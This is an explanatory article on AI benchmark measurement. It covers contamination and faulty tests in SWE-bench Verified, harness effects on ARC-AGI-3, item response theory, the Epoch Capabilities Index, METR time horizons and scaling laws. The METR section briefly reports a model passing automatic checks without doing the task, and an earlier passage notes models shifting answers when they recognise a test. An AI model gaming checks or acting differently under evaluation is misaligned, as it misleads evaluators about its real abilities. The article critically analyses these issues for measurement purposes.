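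### Seen questions, faulty answer keys and practice

Contamination occurs when test items or their answers are in a model's training data, so the score partly measures memory. The risk is high because test items often come from public sources. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 38% of benchmarks reused material from human examinations or other existing sources.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, became a standard measure of coding ability after OpenAI published it in 2024. Each problem is a bug that programmers had reported and fixed in one of 12 public software projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix. Its solution counts only if it passes tests that the model cannot see.

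The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected other correct solutions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the problem description did not mention, and 5.1% had other faults. One test, for instance, imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description does not mention, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

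The audit covered only problems that o3 found difficult, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. Still, the faulty problems number 82, or 16% of the 500. A model that failed all of these and solved the rest would score 83.6%. A score well above that would suggest that the model had information that was not in the problem descriptions.

OpenAI found signs of such knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not specify, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each problem: a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for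 some problems. OpenAI does not estimate how many points this exposure added, but it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Later in 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too.

A developer can also train a model for a test without showing it any of the items, by using similar problems in the same format. Sühr and colleagues explain how this distorts comparisons on MMLU, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A gain of ten percentage points in law raises the plain average over these questions by 8.5 points, while the same gain in chemistry raises it by only 1.5, yet there is no reason to think law is a better indicator of general capability. One way to make scores fairer is to give every model the same extra training on the test task before comparing them. Models may also behave differently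 when they recognise a test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a finding that models' answers to personality questions shifted by up to 1.2 standard deviations towards what is socially desirable.

Rankings can stay stable despite some of these problems. Sühr and colleagues cite a study in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks. The models' accuracy changed but their order did not, which is reassuring for a buyer who only needs a ranking. However, Sühr and colleagues add that rankings are stable only when the models have the same training data, and competing language models usually do not.

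### The system behind the score

A model's score depends on how the tester presents the items, even when the items are sound and no model has seen them. Wang and colleagues distinguish two effects of changing a prompt. If paraphrasing a question moves scores up and down at random, the test is less reliable. If telling the model to play a certain role consistently raises its scores, the prompt may have introduced a second construct, which is a validity problem. Strict answer formats, which Bean and colleagues found in 21% of benchmarks, can also lower a model's score when its answers are correct but wrongly formatted.

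For tasks with many steps, the tester also has to decide what information the model keeps between steps. A program called a harness controls this. It passes each new situation to the model, carries out the model's actions, and stores some record of them. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for GPT-6 Astra, both published on the same day in September 2026. The model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

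The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The choice of harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

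OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra confirm that the effect is large.

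Astra was the same model in both harnesses, so neither score is a property of the model alone. A customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's memory features learns more from the Provider Adapter score. Someone comparing models from different developers needs the Standard harness, because it gives every model the same interface. But a common interface can put a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to rely on retained reasoning. People also remember their thoughts from one move to the next, which is a reason to use the Provider Adapter when comparing models with people. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

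Mixing the two kinds of result produces a false comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own earlier coverage, like much other reporting, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's comparable score was 62.7%.

### Skill, ability and generality

Chollet argues that even on a clean test in an ideal harness, a high score shows only skill at a task, and developers can produce as much skill as they like by adding training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have acquired the skill through a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill may instead come from its programmers, in which case it is evidence of their intelligence. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, taking into account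 its prior knowledge, its experience, the range of tasks and how difficult it is to generalise to them. He accepts that skill is the right measure when a system only has to do the task as specified.

ARC-AGI-3 partly applies this idea by counting actions. In the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed them, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way. The result is good evidence that a language model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game quickly. But Chollet's definition also counts training as experience, and the action count leaves training out. A system that had practised on thousands of similar games might learn a new one just as fast. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and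 definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

Dhar and colleagues would drop the concept of intelligence from evaluation and measure generality instead. They define it as expected performance over a distribution of tasks:

E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

where f_M(t) is the performance of model M on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of each task. The definition does not assume that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, or that a single inner capacity explains success. To the objection that intelligence is real, they reply that overlapping demands between tasks can explain the correlations, much as Thomson argued about people. Intelligence may exist, they say, but evaluators gain nothing practical by assuming it.

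One difficulty is choosing Q. Averaging over 16 tasks instead of one reduces the error of the estimate to about a quarter of its size, but only if the tasks are independent random draws from Q. Nobody has a list of everything people will ask of a model, and only 17% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used random sampling even to choose their items. The average is therefore most useful for tasks like those already in the sample. For other kinds of task, it still matters whether a common capacity lies behind the scores, as it does with the general factor.

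The proposal also contains a second definition that conflicts with the first. Dhar and colleagues argue that an average is not enough, because one system may fail on easy tasks and another only on hard ones. They therefore measure how widely a system's successes spread over levels of difficulty:

S² = ∫(h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

where ψ(h) is the average success at difficulty h, and h̄ is the mean difficulty weighted by success. They call 1/S a direct measure of generality. But suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 1 and another solves every task up to difficulty 4, and both fail at everything harder. By this formula, the first system is eight times as general as the second, although the second can do everything the first can and more. The measure may describe how predictable a system's failures are, but it cannot replace a measure of how capable the system is.

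Chollet's objection also applies to the average score, because a developer could raise that score by preparing the system for one task after another, without necessarily making it better at tasks outside the sample.

### Whether measures of scale avoid these faults

Parameter count and training compute avoid several of these faults because they do not depend on test items. Leaked answers, new prompts and faulty answer keys do not change them. For the same reason, they do not measure behaviour. A regulator who knew both numbers exactly would still not know whether a model could repair a program or learn a game. Astra's parameter count and training compute were the same when it scored 62.7% as when it scored 99.9%.

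Using scale as a proxy for capability also requires evidence of validity. Researchers have to show that models are more capable when they are larger or trained for longer, and they usually do this with benchmarks. Contaminated items and faulty answer keys can therefore distort the measured relationship between scale and capability, even though the measure of size is exact. Sühr and colleagues raise the possibility that benchmark scores correlate with one another because they all reflect the amount of compute used in pre-training, which may or may not be the same as intelligence.

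## Putting all systems on one capability scale

Language models from 2023 and 2026 have seldom taken the same tests, because testers tend to stop using a benchmark once new models get nearly everything right. If an old model scores 70% on an easy benchmark and a new model scores 70% on a hard one, the new model is more capable. Schools have a similar problem when pupils sit different exams. Psychologists address this with item response theory, a family of models that give the probability of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* presents it as psychology's way of separating a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the test.

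### How item response theory works

A common version uses this formula:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

P is the test-taker's chance of answering the item correctly. Ability and difficulty are in the same units, and P is 50% when they are equal. The number a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply P rises with ability.

On an item with a = 1 and difficulty 0, a test-taker with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of answering correctly, one with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance, and one with an ability of 4 has a 98% chance. The step from 1 to 2 adds 15 percentage points, while the step from 2 to 4, which is twice as long, adds only 10. Percentages therefore bunch together near the top for strong test-takers and near the bottom for weak ones. But each extra unit of ability here multiplies the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, by about 2.7 anywhere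 on the scale.

If a is 2 instead, a test-taker one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and one who is one unit below succeeds 12% of the time. If a is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the item barely separates the two test-takers.

Abilities and difficulties are not directly observable, so a program estimates them together. It searches for the values that make the recorded answers most probable.

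### Linking tests and shortening them

Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard test, and a third model took both. For simplicity, we treat each test as a single item with a = 1 and its score as a probability. The third model scored 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one, which puts it two units above the easy test and two units below the hard one, so the tests are four units apart. The old model scored 73% on the easy test and the new model scored 73% on the hard test, so each is one unit above the test it took. The new model is therefore four units more able than the old one, even though they got the same score on different tests. The formula also predicts that the old model would score about 5% on the hard test.

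The accuracy of this comparison depends on the third model, which links the two tests. If that model had been trained on some of the easier test's questions and scored 95% on that test instead of 88%, the estimated gap between the tests would grow from four units to five. The new model's estimated lead over the old one would also grow by one unit, even though neither model's answers had changed. Using many linking models protects against a problem with any one of them, but not against questions that all of them were trained on.

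Testers can use the same theory to decide which questions to keep. In the formula above, the information an item gives about a test-taker's ability is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when P is 50%. The item with difficulty 0 gives about 14 times as much information about a test-taker of ability 0 as about one of ability 4, who will almost certainly get it right. Doubling the discrimination quadruples the information at the point where P is 50%. A benchmark with thousands of questions usually contains many that are far too easy, far too hard or poor at separating test-takers, and testers can drop these without losing much information.

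Gignac and Ilić (2025), in *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks*, used standard procedures for selecting test questions to shorten AI benchmarks, some with thousands of questions, to 58–60 questions each. This greatly reduces the work of testing many models, and the short versions had reliabilities of 0.959 to 0.989, comparable to those of well-designed intelligence tests. But reliability, like the correlation between two tests, falls when the test-takers are more similar in ability. If a test has a reliability of 0.96 in a varied sample, its reliability is only about 0.86 among models whose abilities are half as spread out, so 60 questions may be too few to distinguish the most capable models from each other.

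A short test also needs the right range of difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off facing someone who writes 1,000 questions. If all of them are about equally difficult, the benchmark detects small differences between models near that level and none elsewhere. If the difficulties vary widely, it covers more models but measures each less precisely. Linking many benchmarks is a way to get both range and precision.

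### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, is the best-known attempt to put AI systems on one capability scale. It gives each model a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which received funding from Google DeepMind, sets out the method.

Ho and colleagues started with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, but they had only 1,324, about a fifth. Some came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent set-up, and others from outside sources, which often do not. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because it would do little to link the benchmarks. When they had results for a model under several test settings, they used the best result. By June 2026, the index drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

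The statistical model is the formula for a single item, applied to a whole benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to discrimination. Ho and colleagues used average scores because the answers to individual questions are often unavailable. This let them include more benchmarks, but it made each benchmark's weight somewhat arbitrary. For example, MMLU has about 16,000 questions but counts as one benchmark. Splitting it in two would roughly double its influence without adding information.

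The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It uses the formula to predict each recorded score, squares the errors and adds them up. If the formula predicts 60% and the model scored 80%, the squared error is 0.04. The program keeps adjusting the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to make the total smaller, with a mild penalty on extreme values. This usually takes a few seconds.

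The scale still needs a zero and a unit, because adding 5 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. That leaves 253 numbers to estimate from the 1,324 scores. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81, and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort 2.65.

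For the public index, Epoch AI stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. With the estimates above, one of the original units would be worth about 24 points, and GPT-4 would come out at 125. The published figure is slightly different, partly because Epoch AI refits everything as new scores arrive. A model's value can therefore change when nobody has tested it again. These are some of the values that Epoch AI published in 2026:

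| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 109.7 | 101.7–114.1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a capability score of 167. The intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 overlap almost completely, so the 0.8-point difference between their scores is no basis for choosing one over the other.

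To interpret an index value, readers need to convert it back into benchmark scores. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort has an index of 142. It scores 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and 19% on FrontierMath, which is much harder.

The formula can estimate a missing score in the same way if enough other models have taken the benchmark. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81% of the variance on average, though this mostly measures how well it fits the data used to estimate it. The index can't predict scores on a benchmark that no model has taken, because there is no estimate of the benchmark's difficulty or slope to put into the formula. For models not yet built, forecasters can only extend the trend. Ho and colleagues tried this with data up to September 2024 and slightly underestimated the next year's progress,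 probably because of the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

### Whether equal steps are equal

An ordinal scale only puts things in order, like finishing places in a race, where the runner-up may be a second or a minute behind the winner. On an interval scale, such as calendar years, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but ratios are meaningless, so the year 2000 is not "twice" the year 1000. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so "twice as long" makes sense.

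Epoch AI treats its index as an interval scale. In theory, it says, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, although other things people care about may not rise in proportion. But the equal steps come from the choice of formula. Suppose someone replaces every capability C with X = exp(C) and every difficulty D with Y = exp(D). The formula becomes

score = X^α / (X^α + Y^α)

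and every predicted score is exactly the same as before. Three successive models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 now have capabilities of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. On the first scale progress is steady, and on the second it is accelerating. Benchmark scores fit both equally well, so they can't show which is right.

Even with the original scale, the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about as well as the S-curve (R² of 0.868 against 0.864). IQ has the same weakness. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, but that does not show that the step from 85 to 100 adds as much intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

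A claim that AI made twice as much progress in one year as in another is therefore meaningful only on the chosen scale. The index is still useful, because a buyer who wants to know which model is better needs only the ranking, and every version of the formula gives the same predicted benchmark scores.

A sudden change of pace also still shows up when the scale changes. Suppose capability rises by 6 points a year until a certain day and by 14 points a year from then on. Any smooth stretching of the scale affects the moments just before and just after that day equally, so the pace still jumps by the same ratio. Ho and colleagues found such a break in April 2024, when the yearly gain of the leading models rose from 0.35 to 0.69 in the study's original units. This is stronger evidence of acceleration than a comparison of two whole years would be, but it isn't conclusive, because analysts have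 to estimate each slope from many months of releases, and the choice of scale matters again over periods that long. In simulations with no acceleration, Ho and colleagues' method still reported one 38% of the time on average.

### Abilities that one number hides

Ho and colleagues assume that one number describes a model's capability, though they acknowledge that this is false. The errors in their predictions show where the assumption fails. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

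These errors fit the "Claudiness" profile that Epoch AI identified. In its analysis, the first principal component captured about half the variance, though the exact share is uncertain because missing scores were estimated from those of similar models. The profile does match Anthropic's known emphasis on coding.

The article then gives two possible explanations for why one dimension explains so much, which it calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. As with Spearman's and Thomson's theories, test scores alone can't distinguish between the two. The article treats the Claude profile as weak evidence for the contingent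 world, because Anthropic's investment in coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If that is right, a rising index is no reason to expect progress on a kind of task that no developer has worked on.

Psychologists handle several abilities with multidimensional item response theory. For two abilities, the formula is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the abilities, a₁ and a₂ are the weights the item gives them, and d sets the difficulty. Suppose one model has 3 for coding and 1 for vision, and another has 1 and 3. Their averages are the same. On a pure coding item with a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0 and d = 2, the first model has a 73% chance of success and the second has 27%. A single scale that put both models at 2 would predict 50% for each. This version of the formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, which is wrong for some tasks. A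 model that can't read a screenshot will not repair the fault shown in it, however well it writes code.

The need for more dimensions is clearest when people and models are on the same scale. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and do little better than chance on specialist science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single order of difficulty fits both groups. In 2026, researchers extended the index to four abilities, which they interpreted as fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capability (carrying out long tasks) and success on older question-and-answer tests. Their test-takers included groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The leading models scored above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning but below the experts in fluid intelligence.

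The more detailed analysis had only about 6% of the possible scores to work from, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, for instance that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. The available scores may therefore be too few to support four numbers, although a single number leaves out real differences between models.

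Epoch AI offers a simpler compromise, with separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI explains that a model with 155 on the general index and 160 on the mathematics index does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general index of 160. A customer with one main use can look at the relevant index. The separate indexes also help with highly specialised models, which may have a low general score but be very good in their own field.

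### The choice of tests and models

If the index measures something broader than its 41 benchmarks, removing some of them should not change it much. Ho and colleagues removed a random selection of benchmarks 100 times, each time recalculating how fast the leading models were improving. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, close to the original 0.55, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64.

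They also looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to particular tests. They estimated capabilities separately from recent benchmarks that a leading developer had reported and from recent benchmarks that none had. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to two or three months of progress at the estimated rate. The difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but with only 9 benchmarks in one group and 10 in the other, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect.

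Randomly removing benchmarks also doesn't test for a bias that most of them share. Ho and colleagues say that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and any random selection from it will lean the same way. Many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared in 2024, at about the same time as the first reasoning models, so some of the apparent acceleration that year may reflect a shift in the tests towards what the new models did best.

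The choice of models has a clearer effect. When Ho and colleagues added their sparse data from before 2023, the estimated rate of progress fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. The launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, says Epoch AI left the early models out because their noisy estimates could be misleading. That is sensible, but it leaves the long-run rate of progress much less certain than the ranking of recent models.

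Faults in a benchmark also carry over into the index. If the faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified limit an honest solver to 83.6%, a curve that rises to 100% will place even a perfect programmer only 1.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, assuming a slope of 1. The difficulty of new benchmarks is also uncertain because most models score close to zero on them, where the curve is almost flat. Ho and colleagues think their method therefore tends to overestimate how hard these benchmarks are.

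Two indexes built by the same method can differ because they use different tests. According to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the organisation, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's index for its own use, using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have been tested on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so Anthropic's values cannot be directly compared with Epoch AI's.

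### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures capability in human working time. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and estimates the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The calculation is a form of item response theory in which the difficulty of a task is the logarithm of the time people need, so testers can measure difficulty without looking at any model's scores. Written ratings of what an item demands serve the same purpose. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour, each halving of task length lowers difficulty by one unit, and the slope is 1. The model would succeed on 73% of half-hour tasks, 88% of quarter-hour tasks and 27% of two-hour tasks.

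The two scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the index to the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variance, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. The index did not include METR's tasks at its launch, so the agreement does not come from including them. But some of the agreement reflects progress over time, as with the correlations between benchmarks.

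In minutes, the fitted relationship is

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

It gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. A steady rise in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, which doubles with roughly every 5 points, as Epoch AI found at launch. Progress across the same models can look gradual or explosive, depending on which measure is on the chart's vertical axis.

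Time has a true zero, so a two-hour horizon is twice a one-hour horizon, but a model with twice the horizon is not necessarily twice as capable. METR estimates horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about ten weeks later. If capability were proportional to the horizon, it would have increased more in those ten weeks than in the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5. The index rose by 5 points over the same period.

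The horizon is easier to understand than the index, but it covers a narrower range of work. It also depends on which people do the tasks, since an engineer who already knows a piece of software may finish much faster than a newcomer. A model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily replace someone for a working day, because it fails at half the tasks of that length and the tasks are tidier than most jobs.

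Estimates of long horizons also depend heavily on a handful of results, because few test tasks are that long. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by passing the automatic check without doing the task as intended. METR estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted these attempts as failures and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A third way of scoring them gave 71 hours. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At 5 points per doubling, that would be about 23 points on Epoch AI's index, more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

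## Parameter count as a proxy

A buyer choosing between a model with 70 billion parameters and one with 7 billion will probably guess that the larger one is more capable. That guess assumes that more parameters lower a model's prediction error and that lower prediction error goes with greater ability, but each of these is true only under certain conditions. Using parameter count as a proxy for capability also assumes that the count is exact, freely available and fixed before any testing, which is not the case for many of the most widely used models.

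### From parameters to prediction error

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to that token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39. Prediction error is the average loss over a large body of text.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of the parameter count N:

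L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076

where N₀ is a constant that depends on how the text is divided into tokens. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, which is a good reason to summarise a network by its number of parameters.

The formula assumes that data and training time are not the bottleneck. Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns when they increased N without adding data, but they still advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data. Developers later trained several models with 175 to 530 billion parameters on only about 300 billion tokens each.

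Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that this was too little data. They fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training data. Adding parameters cannot reduce the third term, because the terms are added together. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, developers should increase size and data in equal proportions. They attribute the earlier advice partly to a training schedule that did not suit shorter runs, and partly to the use of smaller models.

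"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an existing model with four times as many parameters. The predicted losses below come from putting each model's parameter count (N) and number of training tokens (D) into a corrected version of the formula.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
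| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Gopher's larger size lowers its predicted loss by 0.03 compared with Chinchilla's, but its smaller training set raises it by almost twice as much. By the same formula, a model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would need about 2.2 trillion parameters to match Chinchilla. The gap in predicted loss is small, equivalent to raising the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to 13.9%, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher on MMLU and did better in 51 of the test's 57 subjects.

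This comparison covers only two large models, which also differed in their training algorithm and slightly in how they divided text into tokens. Chinchilla had also seen more text, which may have included more of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore give less weight to tests of text prediction than to MMLU and BIG-bench, where they consider this less of a concern. Chinchilla's advantage is still consistent enough to be strong evidence that a model can be four times larger than another and less capable.

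The corrected formula comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the coefficients for publication made the fit worse. The original estimates implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had 20. The new estimates are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658, which imply a ratio of about 20. The coefficients are still uncertain, and B has a standard error of 1,293.

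The formula describes training runs well. In *Skaling* (2026), it accounted for 99.5% of the variance in loss across one large set of runs. A version in which the effects of size and data interact roughly halved the error in predicting loss on new runs of similar size and cut it by about two-thirds for larger models. The first premise is therefore sound if it means that extra parameters lower a model's prediction error when the amount and quality of the data stay the same.

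### From prediction error to ability

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested the second premise on 31 public models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They measured prediction error by how well each model could be used to compress text. A program can compress text with a language model by giving likely tokens short codes and unlikely tokens long ones. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one eighth takes three. Because models divide text into tokens differently, they compared bits per character. They used recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers that were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

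Models that needed fewer bits per character scored higher on the benchmarks. The correlation between bits and average score was −0.93, and a straight line predicted the scores with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was about −0.95. The overall correlation covers only the 19 general-purpose models, because the others did not take all the tests. These 19 came from several companies and had different designs, so the result does not depend on comparing versions of one model.

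The correlation between mathematics scores and compression depends on the type of text compressed, and Huang and colleagues found it was much weaker for ordinary web pages. They excluded Alibaba's three Qwen models from the mathematics results because these models assigned suspiciously high probabilities to benchmark questions, including test questions from the MATH benchmark. The Qwen models also generally scored higher than their compression predicted. Excluding them was reasonable, but it means the correlation describes only models not suspected of training on benchmark questions.

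The straight line may also be only the middle of a curve. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses an S-curve to convert loss into benchmark scores, because most of its small models did no better than random guessing even though their losses differed. Huang and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to well-trained models that already have the relevant abilities. A falling loss therefore doesn't guarantee success on a kind of task that all current models fail.

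The study's most serious limitation is that it covered only base models, which are pre-trained but not post-trained, while the public mostly uses post-trained models. Post-training changes what a model predicts, so its loss on ordinary text no longer tracks its ability in the same way. The instruction-trained GPT-3 models in Burnell and colleagues' data are an example.

For base models, prediction error is a better proxy for ability than parameter count, because it reflects the model's training data and design as well as its size. But measuring it requires running the finished model, whereas parameter count is known before training.

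### How well size predicts ability across models

If both premises always held, ability would rise steadily with parameter count in any collection of models. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.59) between parameter count and scores on their general factor for 577 models, after excluding two very large ones as outliers. Squaring that correlation shows that parameter count accounts for 29% of the variance in scores, slightly more than the "approximately 25%" they report. The rank correlation, which does not assume a straight-line relationship, was 0.62.

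General ability rose steeply with parameter count up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and rose slowly from 30 to 80 billion. Only ten models had more than 80 billion parameters, and half of the sample had fewer than about 7.2 billion, so the study provides little evidence about very large models. Modified copies in the sample may weaken the correlation, because a copy usually keeps the original's parameter count even when the modification has made it more capable.

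In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested a single ability in 41 open models. In each test passage, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it, either in view of the first character or while that character is away. The passage ends with something like "John thinks the book is in the", and the model is correct if it gives a higher probability to the place where John would expect the book to be. The models averaged 56.4%, the best scored 74.5%, and people scored 82.7%.

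Parameter count, number of training tokens and instruction training together accounted for 44% of the variance in accuracy. Only parameter count had a statistically significant effect, and accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in it. This is weak evidence that data doesn't matter, because the 41 models came from only five families, and models in a family usually share much of their training. The best model, OLMo 2 13B, had 13 billion parameters, while the largest had 32 billion.

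Parameter count is a better guide to capability when models are otherwise similar. *CogToM* (2026), which tests reasoning about other people's thoughts, finds that larger models do better within a family and release period. For example, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 beats the 7-billion version, but the later Qwen2.5-7B beats both the 13-billion version and the still larger Mixtral-8x7B. *CyberCertBench* (2026) similarly finds that recent models with 14 to 32 billion parameters compete with much larger older ones on questions from cybersecurity certificates.

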